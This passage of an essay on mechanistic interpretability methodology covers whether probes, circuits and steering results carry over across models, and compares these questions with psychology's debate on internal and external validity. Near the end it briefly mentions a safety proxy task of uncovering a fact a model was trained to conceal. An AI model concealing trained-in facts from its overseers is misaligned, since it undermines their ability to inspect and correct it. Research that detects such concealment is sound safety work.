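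Ablating the information at the line break had almost no effect on error detection at any layer, whereas in the original study it had partly disrupted confidence ratings. Ablating the last token of the answer had a much larger effect, lowering d′ to −0.21 at layer 22.

Kumaran and colleagues suspected that each position could compensate for the loss of the other, so they ablated both. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both positions ablated. This fits their explanation that the two positions carry the same information, but ablating two positions might do more damage than ablating one even if they carried different information. A useful control would be to ablate the answer token together with the token after the line break.

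#### A second kind of question

The new task, checking an answer, still used trivia questions, so Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They analysed only the 3,395 "neutral" cases, because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the rest.

Activations at the line break again predicted whether Gemma would accept its answer, with an AUROC of 0.868, against 0.534 for its confidence rating. They predicted successful corrections even better than on trivia. But a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on the other:

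| What the probe predicted | Trained and tested on trivia | Trained and tested on MNLI | Trained on trivia, tested on MNLI | Trained on MNLI, tested on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would accept its answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 |
| Whether a changed answer would be right, when the first was wrong | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.477 |

For accepting answers, transfer worked well in only one direction, as it did for many of the circuits for different versions of one task. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe picked up a general signal of doubt, while the trivia probe relied on information specific to trivia. For successful corrections, transfer worked poorly in both directions. This may be because correcting a fact and correcting a judgment about two statements depend on different knowledge.

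#### What the follow-up adds

The patching result makes the original finding more general in one respect, because it shows that information at the line break can affect a yes-or-no judgment as well as a confidence rating on a ten-point scale. The ablation result makes the line break look less important, since Gemma could detect errors just as well without it.

The evidence from MNLI is weaker than the evidence from trivia. Kumaran and colleagues say their findings hold on both, but they did the patching and ablation only on trivia. For MNLI, they showed that the information is present at the line break, but not that the model uses it.

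It is also uncertain whether the same signal underlies confidence and error detection. The patch restored everything at the line break, including information about the question and answer as well as any confidence signal. The probe's score correlated at 0.60 with Gemma's confidence ratings, so the two are related but far from identical. A more direct test would apply the steering direction from the original confidence experiment, unchanged, while Gemma checks its answers, and see whether Gemma accepts more of them when steered one way and fewer when steered the other way.

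## Do findings hold in other models?

Wang and colleagues tested 100,000 sentences, but on only one model, GPT-2 small. Training starts from random weights, so if OpenAI had repeated the training run with different starting weights, it would have got a different network. That network might handle indirect objects differently, and running more prompts through the original model can't show whether it would.

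In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. He argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other instances a finding applies to. Researchers also can't draw a representative sample of instances, because the available models are those that companies and laboratories built for their own purposes.

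### What would count as the same mechanism?

Suppose a researcher finds that head 1 in layer 3 of a model copies names. There is no reason to expect the same of head 1 in layer 3 of a second model, even one with the same design, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary. If the second model has more layers, layer 3 of the first model has no obvious counterpart in it.

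Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond. Induction heads can illustrate them all:

| Correspondence | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that continue repeated patterns |
| Position | These heads are at a similar relative depth in both |
| Time of emergence | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in both |
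| Relation to other parts | In both, they work with another head that attends to the previous token |
| Configuration | In both, their weights lie in the same region of weight space (the space of all values the weights could take) |

Earlier research supports the first four claims, while the fifth is only an illustration. In Trott's view, two circuits need only match in function to count as doing the same thing. The other correspondences give researchers more confidence that the match is real. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without anyone first interpreting either.

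### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested two of the five correspondences, position and time of emergence, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size, the developers have released nine training runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model at 16 checkpoints and gave every head a score:

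score = average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it

At each checkpoint he took the highest score of any head in the model. This score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. The shared onset is better evidence of agreement than these correlations, which may overstate it because any two curves that start flat and then rise will correlate strongly.

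The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and their positions agreed little between model sizes.

Trott measured attention patterns without intervening, so he acknowledges that his results can show that the heads have similar attention patterns but not that they contribute to predictions in the same way. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, added ablations in a study of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, and measured how well the model's activations predicted people's judgments of whether two uses had related meanings.

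In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most such attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Ablating the chosen heads in the main version of this model removed about 21 percentage points more of its original score than ablating control heads in the same layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra loss was less than 1 point. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads may have compensated for the ablated ones. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations in the other seeds, so it is unclear whether similar-looking heads matter equally in each.

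#### Retraining the same design

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained 26 small model designs from scratch, most 50 times and the largest, GPT-2 small, 5 times. They matched each attention head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other networks, then averaged the similarities.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Similarity was higher when training included a form of weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but weight decay hardly affected how well the networks predicted text. Two teams could therefore train equally good models with different heads and not notice the cause from the models' performance.

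Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream was more stable than the heads. If so, claims about the residual stream may transfer better than claims about particular heads. But they used a different measure of similarity for each, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

#### Objections to looking for general findings

Trott considers the objection that interpretability only needs to describe individual models. He replies that the field does look for universal circuits, and that its task would be much harder if every model needed its own study. To the objection that automated tools could analyse each new model from scratch, he answers that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar to make sense of the results. This seems right for science, but an engineer who could easily examine the one model in use would have little reason to extrapolate from others.

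Others might object that function alone is enough to identify a circuit. Trott agrees that function is the minimum, but thinks it is still informative if two circuits with the same function emerge at different times, especially if another difference between the models explains why. Another objection is that his own test was too easy. He replies that he meant it as a lower bound, since a search for general findings should at least succeed with simple heads in closely related models. Trott accepts that the question is hard to study because few developers release several seeds or checkpoints, but he does not think this makes it less important.

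### Circuits across training and model size

Before Trott's study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks included identifying indirect objects and completing a range of years.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which raised the score of the next item in a sequence, lost this function late in training, just as a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

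To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect object circuit into three steps. At each step, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating every component that could have played a part:

importance = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating all the possible components

This was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the choice of name. It did not change dramatically during training in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuit searches can return different connections even within one model, so testing what the parts do, as here, is more informative than comparing lists of them.

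The 160-million-parameter model did not use the "duplicate-token" heads found in the larger models. Some heads that lower the score of repeated words worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the wrong name's score.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that studying a small model can be informative about larger ones. They caution that all their models belonged to one family and were trained on the same data, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The shared data could also explain why abilities emerged at similar times.

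### The same task in different families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different training pipelines: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The last is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by where they attend and ablated each group. On the indirect object task, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

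| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B (90.4% when intact) | OLMo 1B (87.8%) | OLMoE (58.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model, so even a claim about function may not carry over to other models. All three models completed ranges of years almost perfectly, but ablating the five heads that seemed most specific to this task lowered performance by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

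The models differ less on indirect objects than the table suggests. Ablating OLMoE's inhibition heads did not lower its accuracy, but it cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Inhibition heads therefore contributed in all three models.

Xu's result for Pythia also seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers were important in this model family. This may be because Xu chose heads by their attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only those whose ablation affected the answer. Other heads could also have compensated in Xu's test, hiding the name movers' contribution.

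Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. Small differences in wording are unlikely to explain this gap, so the set-up needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison between models.

#### Tests on larger models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) studied two code models with about 7 billion parameters, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek. For each of 58 Python constructs, such as a "for" loop, Wilam found the MLP neurons that were active whenever the construct appeared, then calculated the share that did not respond to the keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam did the same for 57 Rust constructs.

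The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, though some of this agreement could come from using the same prompts for both. But the share peaked at around layers 17–19 in the Qwen model and layers 6–7 in the DeepSeek model, so a researcher who copied a layer number from one model to the other would probably look in the wrong place.

Other recent results follow a similar pattern. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traced how hints in a prompt change a model's answer in several model families. The heads involved had different index numbers in different families, and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the circuit was much more spread out, with no heads that met the definition of a "reader" of the hint. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found 80 heads in each model that mattered across many types of word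 relation. A search limited to one family of relations also found, on average, about 41 of these heads in Mistral 7B and 46 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 6 and 8 expected by chance. The amount of sharing was therefore similar in the two models, although their heads can't be matched by index number.

### Steering methods on up to 36 models

Results for steering have been less encouraging. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a few models.

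The first method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, to make answers more factual. DoLa was first tested on the original Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, using questions that invite common misconceptions. Even with the best settings they found, accuracy rose in only two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. In Llama 7B, one of the two that improved, it rose from 26% to 32%.

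The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, a model will usually continue with the opposite of the next word. A function vector is the combined average output of selected attention heads on such prompts, which researchers add to the residual stream when there are no examples. A task vector is the residual stream itself at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy with five examples each method recovered on 11 tasks:

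| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% of cases | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

A case is one model on one task. These figures favour the methods because the researchers chose the best settings for each case after seeing the results. But task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

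Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions, including that a handful of attention heads carries the information about a task. In a Mistral model asked for capital cities, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. They found no general pattern linking failures to features such as the number of layers or heads, and could not separate the effects of training data from those of other differences between the models.

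Later work suggests that some failures are predictable. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer had no effect, while steering at layer 22 changed its answer for Big Ben's location to Paris. In four models, a measure of how easily the answer can be read from each layer predicted where steering would work. But Da Silva and colleagues had already tried every layer for function and task vectors, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the failures that remained. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across model families, steering also tends to work better when the two sets of activations used to build the direction are clearly separated.

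#### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits in different models, while Da Silva and colleagues found that steering often failed. The results are compatible, because the studies measured different things:

| | Circuits across training and size | Steering across families |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers carried over | A description of the roles that heads play | A procedure for changing behaviour |
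| What they chose anew for each model | The heads that fill those roles | The vector, the layer and other settings |
| What counted as success | The expected heads account for much of the effect | The model recovers a given share of its accuracy |
| Models | One family, with shared training data | Up to 14 families |

The same role can exist in every model even if the best way to influence it varies. If a task relies on five heads in one model and 500 in another, both models may compute the answer in the same way, but a vector built from five heads will work only in the first. The disagreement may also come partly from the choice of models, since Da Silva and colleagues included a far more varied set.

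Steering can change the output of two models even when the effect depends on using the intended direction in only one of them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other directions of the same size. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four other directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors that should not have produced the behaviour scored 0.61 to 0.67.

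## Arguments for tight control and for breadth

A researcher who has found an attention head that matters on one set of prompts can then add more controls or move on to other tasks and models. Few have time for both, and interpretability researchers disagree about which should come first. Psychologists have argued over the same choice since at least the 1960s, and most of the arguments in interpretability have a counterpart in their debate.

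### The dispute in psychology

#### Internal validity as the minimum

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley's 1963 handbook chapter for educational researchers, lists eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. It calls internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment. For example, if a new textbook did not cause a class's marks to improve, there is no textbook effect to generalise to other classes.

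They also thought that the two kinds of validity often conflict. For example, testing what pupils know before a lesson makes it easier to measure what the lesson adds. But the test may also alert pupils to the material, so the lesson might work less well in schools that skip the test.

Campbell and Stanley's ideal was a design that is both tightly controlled and general, and they did not think researchers should settle for narrow results. They expected a finding to need replication under other conditions before it became an established part of science. They also doubted that single experiments would settle many disputes. When competent researchers disagree strongly, each has probably observed something true, so it is more useful to vary the conditions and see how the effect changes.

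#### Good experiments that don't add up

The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell had a different complaint. In Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either/or questions they were asking about them, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He admired the experiments, but doubted that another thirty years of them would produce a science of the mind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

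1. Psychologists find a phenomenon and run small experiments on it, usually to decide between two options.
2. Later papers use only a brief verbal summary of each result, so nobody checks whether the details of different experiments fit together.
3. People can do the same task by different methods, so someone can always propose a new method that explains an old result.
4. The questions therefore stay open, however good the individual experiments are.

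One of Newell's examples concerned people who hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right at the same time. They find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then those from the other than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this, and a new one had just offered another explanation. Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter.

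He also warned against averaging over methods. If each person learns something in a single jump, but at different times, the average score rises smoothly and seems to show gradual learning. A circuit search can mislead in the same way when it merges two mechanisms into one circuit with a high faithfulness score.

Newell proposed building models complete enough to carry out a task, directing many studies at one complex task such as chess, or writing a single program that could do many experimental tasks. Only the last of these is breadth in the usual sense, and he was not asking for looser experiments.

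Interpretability researchers are better placed to combine their results, because every study of GPT-2 small examines the same weights. If two papers assign different roles to the same head, anyone can run both interventions on both sets of prompts. The third premise still applies, though, since a model can also solve two versions of a task in different ways. Finding more circuits will not explain the model as a whole unless someone also tests them together.

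#### One video, two thousand people

Psychologists usually want to generalize about people, so their statistics allow for differences between people. They often want to generalize about words or pictures too, but treat the ones they used as if no others existed. The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed this out in 1973. His research summary, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, describes the resulting claims as often "wildly exaggerated".

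Tal Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis* (2022), extended the criticism to tasks, instructions, research sites and anything else that an experimenter could change without changing the question. His main example is "verbal overshadowing", in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In the original experiment, participants watched a video of a crime, then either described the culprit or named countries and their capitals. Those who gave a description were later worse at picking out the culprit. A replication with more than 2,000 people at 31 sites found the effect again, and its report described the effect as robust, although every site used the same video.

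Yarkoni reanalysed the data with an added term for how much the effect might differ between videos. The data could not supply a value for this term, so he tried several:

| Assumed variance from unmeasured factors | What happens to the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 0 (the usual assumption) | Clearly different from zero |
| 0.05 (less than the 0.075 measured between sites) | The 95% interval includes zero |
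| 0.5 (about the variation left over within sites) | The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 0.91, almost the full possible range |

The calculation shows that 2,000 people watching one video provide almost no evidence about other videos. Because the variances are assumptions, it does not show that the effect would disappear with another video. Details of the procedure may also matter. The researchers ran the replication twice because of a timing error, and the effect was markedly stronger when a 20-minute delay came before the task.

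In interpretability experiments, prompts play the role of both the participants and the stimuli in a study of people. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences for a claim about indirect objects in general.

#### Experiments that need not resemble the world

Some experiments do not need a representative sample. Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics often fault laboratory studies for failing to support generalisations that the researchers never intended:

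1. A theory predicts what should happen under certain conditions, including conditions that exist only in a laboratory.
2. If the prediction fails there, the theory is wrong as it stands.
3. An experiment can therefore test the theory without resembling everyday life.

Mook used a standard example, Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys. According to one theory, infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow gave young monkeys a wire "mother" that supplied milk and a cloth one that did not, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. No wild monkey faces this choice, but the result still counts against the theory.

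The entity binding experiment with lists of 20 groups worked the same way. People rarely give a chatbot such a list, but if a model always retrieved the answer by its exact position, it should have done so there too.

Mook added that an experiment can be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. Yarkoni's answer is that showing something can happen is informative only if there was good reason to doubt it. For example, people's memories are limited and noisy and interfere with one another, so describing a face must sometimes make it harder to recognise, and it must sometimes help too. Researchers would no longer learn much from a demonstration that some attention head can copy a name from one place to another, but one case of a model reporting a change to its own activations was informative.

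Mook's defence therefore covers experiments that test a definite prediction or show that something surprising is possible. It does not justify generalizing from one set of prompts to language models as a whole.

Researchers can also measure whether laboratory findings hold elsewhere. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* recounts, Craig Anderson and his colleagues compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of effect sizes. Anonymity increased aggression by similar amounts in both settings, but the difference between men and women in willingness to help reversed direction. All 38 topics had enough studies to average, so they probably included few findings that had failed early. Greg Mitchell made a larger comparison in 2012 and found that agreement varied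 a good deal between branches of psychology.

No interpretability study has made a comparison on this scale. Few even compare artificial and ordinary prompts directly, as Li and colleagues did with letters and short reports.

#### Narrow scope as the price of certainty

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that randomised trials "clinch" their conclusions, meaning that the conclusion follows by deduction if the trial meets all its assumptions. But that conclusion is only about the people who took part. Concluding that the treatment will work in another town requires further premises about that town. Those premises usually come from less rigorous sources, and the whole argument is only as secure as its weakest premise.

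Activation patching leaves almost no doubt about how changing an activation affected one output, but extending that result to new prompts requires a further assumption of the kind that Pearl and Bareinboim's formula makes explicit.

#### Sampling a space of experiments

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) return to Newell's complaint in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. They argue that social and behavioural scientists run one experiment at a time and expect the published literature to integrate the results, which happens inefficiently or not at all.

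Their alternative is "integrative experiment design". Researchers first list the ways experiments on a question could differ, such as group size, reward or time limit. These dimensions define a space in which each point is a possible experiment. Researchers then sample many points, run those experiments, and judge theories by how well they predict results at untested points. Anyone can compare the experiments because they share one set of dimensions.

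The number of combinations of prompt properties grows quickly. Ten properties with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so researchers would have to choose a sample.

Some commentators replied that in many areas scientists are still working out which experiments capture what they want to study, so mapping the space too early could commit them to the wrong dimensions. This is a real concern in interpretability. A researcher who had listed only prompt length, topic and wording would have missed the order of the letters, which mattered a great deal in Li and colleagues' experiments. A few careful single-task studies are a good way to find out which dimensions to include.

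### Is the trade-off forced?

Campbell and Stanley held that no experiment can be interpreted without internal validity, and that internal validity often conflicts with external validity. María Jiménez-Buedo and Luis Miller asked in *Why a Trade-Off?* (2010) whether these common views are compatible. If researchers cannot tell what caused a study's result, they have no causal finding to apply elsewhere, so giving up internal validity can hardly improve external validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also criticised the usual argument that the trade-off arises because laboratories are artificial.

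It helps to spell out the argument for a trade-off in terms of prompts:

1. To attribute a difference in output to one activation, a researcher must hold everything else constant.
2. A study provides no information about the effects of anything it holds constant.
3. So the better the control, the less the study says about other conditions.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise only requires other factors to stay constant within each comparison. A researcher can run a short English prompt with and without the intervention, then do the same with a long French one. Length and language vary only between the pairs, so the study gains information about both without losing control.

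#### What breadth does to precision

Yarkoni describes a trade-off between how precisely a study estimates an effect and how broadly its conclusion applies. With a language model, this trade-off depends more on the conclusion than on the design. Suppose that an ablation's effect on the logit difference varies between sentence templates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and between prompts from the same template with a standard deviation of 0.5 as well. If a researcher tests T templates with n prompts each, the standard error of the average effect is

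standard error for templates in general = √(0.5² / T + 0.5² / (T × n))

If the conclusion covers only the templates in the study, the first term drops out. Here are three ways to use 1,000 prompts:

| Design | Standard error for these templates only | Standard error for templates in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 1,000 prompts | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 20 templates, 50 prompts each | 0.016 | 0.11 |
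| 100 templates, 10 prompts each | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Spreading the prompts over more templates improves the last column tenfold without worsening the middle one, though it makes the estimate for any single template less precise. A researcher with only one template also could not tell from the data that the standard error for templates in general is 0.50, not 0.016.

The formula assumes that the templates are a random sample of those the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. In practice, researchers write the templates themselves, and twenty written by one person may all share a feature that affects the result.

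#### A subject that can be reset

Most of the threats on Campbell and Stanley's list arise because people change, remember and drop out. Researchers can copy a model, reset it and test it on thousands of prompts, which removes several of these threats and leaves others in a new form:

| Threat | In experiments on people | In experiments on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| History and maturation | Something else happens, or people grow older or more tired, between measurements | Absent while the weights stay the same |
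| Testing | The first test affects the second | Absent if each prompt starts afresh |
| Several treatments | Effects of an earlier treatment linger | Absent, because nothing remains of the earlier intervention |
| Changes in measurement | Scorers change their standards | Absent for logits, possible when a person or another model grades text |
| Dropout | More people leave one group than the other | Possible when researchers discard prompts that the model gets wrong |
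| Selection of extreme cases | Extreme scores move towards the average on a second test | Possible when researchers pick the best heads or layers on one set of prompts and report the same scores as the result |
| Unrepresentative sample | The participants respond differently from other people | Remains, for both prompts and models |
| Artificial setting | People behave differently because they are in an experiment | Remains, because experimental prompts differ from what users write |

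The threats that disappear are mostly threats to internal validity, along with the threats to external validity that depend on memory. The two that remain unchanged both concern generality. Since control is also unusually easy in mechanistic interpretability, researchers have good reason to put more effort into breadth than a psychologist could, and a narrow study is harder to justify.

#### The costs that remain

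Writing matched prompts still takes skill and time. For the indirect object task, changing one name is enough, but writing two requests that differ only in whether they are harmful is much harder. Even for a simple task, Mueller and colleagues had to choose names that are a single token for every model in their benchmark. A prompt may also need adjusting for each model. For example, the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma.

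Someone also has to interpret each result. A computer can run the same patch on fifty tasks overnight, but a person may need weeks to work out why the patch failed on twelve of them. Automatic methods help find components, but they usually don't show what those components do.

Computing power matters most when components interact. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs, while testing every pair takes about 10.3 million. The number of runs for pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Gradient-based estimates need far less computation, but different methods can give different results.

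Access to model weights may be the hardest limit to overcome. Outside researchers cannot patch a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so they study open-weight models and hope the findings apply to others.

Control and breadth are therefore logically compatible in most of these experiments, but they compete for time and money. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which to pursue first as a matter of strategy.

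### Positions within interpretability

#### Depth first

The case for depth resembles Campbell and Stanley's case for internal validity. If a result is only loosely described, it is unclear what should generalise. For example, repeating the abstention experiment in ten more models could show that the steering works widely, but it would not show whether the direction represents confidence.

Many researchers start with small networks or simple behaviours, expecting to work upwards from well-understood parts. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out that most such work assumes, without any guarantee, that its methods will scale beyond toy problems. Neuroscientists had similar hopes for complete maps of the brain's connections, but critics later said that these projects had "overpromised and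 underdelivered". One reason was that a single circuit rarely corresponds to a single mental operation.

Studying the same prompts in more depth also cannot correct every mistake. For example, further controls on short lists would not have revealed the other mechanisms that models use in long ones. Depth should therefore come first when the interpretation of an effect is in doubt, but if an effect is already well described and nobody has tested it in other settings, doing so is more useful than adding another control.

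#### Stating the scope and testing in natural conditions

Vilas and colleagues want researchers to define the ability they are explaining before they look for its mechanism. For factual recall, they define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The model receives the subject and relation and must supply the attribute, for facts from a stated domain such as political geography. A reader can then see which prompts the explanation should cover. Vilas and colleagues note that papers often don't say whether their explanations should cover GPT-3, all large language models or all transformers.

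They add three demands on the tests:

- A test should be severe, meaning that it would probably expose the hypothesis if the hypothesis were wrong. Researchers can check this by trying their method on a system whose workings they already know. They should also ask whether an untrained model or a rival mechanism would give the same result.
- The explanation should account for failures. A model may fail to recall a fact because it never learned it, or because the prompt did not bring it out, and these failures presumably have different causes.
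- Ideally, researchers should also show that the explanation holds under natural conditions, since users phrase their questions in far more varied ways than experimenters do.

Few studies could meet all these requirements at once. Vilas and colleagues accept that an incomplete mechanism can be worth testing and publishing if it contributes to a fuller explanation later.

#### Matching the claim to the evidence

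An easier remedy is to claim less. Yarkoni recommends titles such as "Transient manipulation of self-reported anger influences small hypothetical charitable donations" instead of "Hot head, warm heart". He also endorses a proposal that most papers include a statement of constraints on generality, describing where the authors expect their findings to apply.

For the indirect object circuit, a statement of scope might be that the result is expected to hold in GPT-2 small for English sentences with two names, one of which occurs twice, but has not been tested on longer passages or names of several tokens. Such a statement takes a paragraph, and other researchers can use it to decide which experiment would be a fair test of the claim.

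Joshi and colleagues ask for similar restraint about causal language. Their proposal concerns what kind of claim an experiment supports, while Yarkoni's concerns how broadly that claim applies. A paper can get one right and the other wrong. For example, "Ablating this head lowers accuracy in language models" describes an intervention accurately but generalises from one model to all language models.

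Modest claims can make a finding sound useless. If every paper describes one model and a handful of templates, someone still has to find out what the results have in common, although scope statements make that easier.

#### Shared benchmarks with hidden test sets

Researchers who invent both a method and the test for it can easily choose a test that suits the method. Mueller and colleagues created MIB partly to prevent this. One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a particular variable of an algorithm inside an activation.

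Both parts use the same four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them, identifying indirect objects and arithmetic, extensively. Mueller and colleagues added multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and a set of school science questions because interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied them, and methods may become tuned to familiar tasks. They also fixed the prompts that supply the patched activations, since changing those prompts can change the task. For example, choosing an indirect object over the other name in the sentence is a different task from choosing it over a random name.

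Anyone can develop a method on the public prompts, but the final score comes from a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

MIB does not score a method on one circuit. It has the method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and plots faithfulness against size. Two scores summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under it, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, the score of the full model, so lower is better. Here are two methods with invented results at only three sizes:

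| | Faithfulness at 0% | At 50% | At 100% | Performance ratio | Distance from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Method A is better at finding components that help with the task. It leaves out those that interfere, so its circuit outperforms the model. Method B describes what the model does more accurately, including its mistakes. Papers that report a single faithfulness score often don't distinguish between these two aims.

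On the real benchmark, the methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate each component's effect on the output or learn which components to keep. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate concepts, did no better than ordinary neurons. This negative result is useful because the features were popular, and a researcher who tested only them might have been satisfied.

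The hidden test set guards against methods that only work for certain names. It protects less against the other problems of transfer, because the private prompts come from the same four tasks. A high score also does not show that a circuit is specific to its task or that no alternative is equally good. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to contain a particular circuit for indirect objects, so that results could be checked against a known answer. But a circuit that people design may be easier to find than one that ordinary training produces.

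#### Many case studies of a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic sought breadth by studying many behaviours of one deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used "circuit tracing", which involves training a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP blocks. The substitute's features often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influence one another and the answer, then tested parts of the graph by intervening in the original model.

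For example, the graph suggested that the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Other case studies covered rhyming poetry, mental arithmetic, medical diagnosis and refusals.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how often the model uses it. "Satisfying" is also the researchers' judgment, not a measure of accuracy.

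This approach covers many behaviours, but each graph describes one prompt. It is most useful for discovering what to study, because it can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for. To find out whether the model usually infers "Texas" first or sometimes recalls "Austin" directly, a researcher would still need to test many prompts of the same kind.

#### Usefulness on practical problems

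Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, and recommend starting from a practical problem in making AI safe. Since researchers often cannot measure progress on such a problem directly, Nanda's team advises them to choose a proxy task they can score, such as uncovering a fact that a model was trained to conceal. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, including asking the model, and using more elaborate ones only if they outperform the simple ones.

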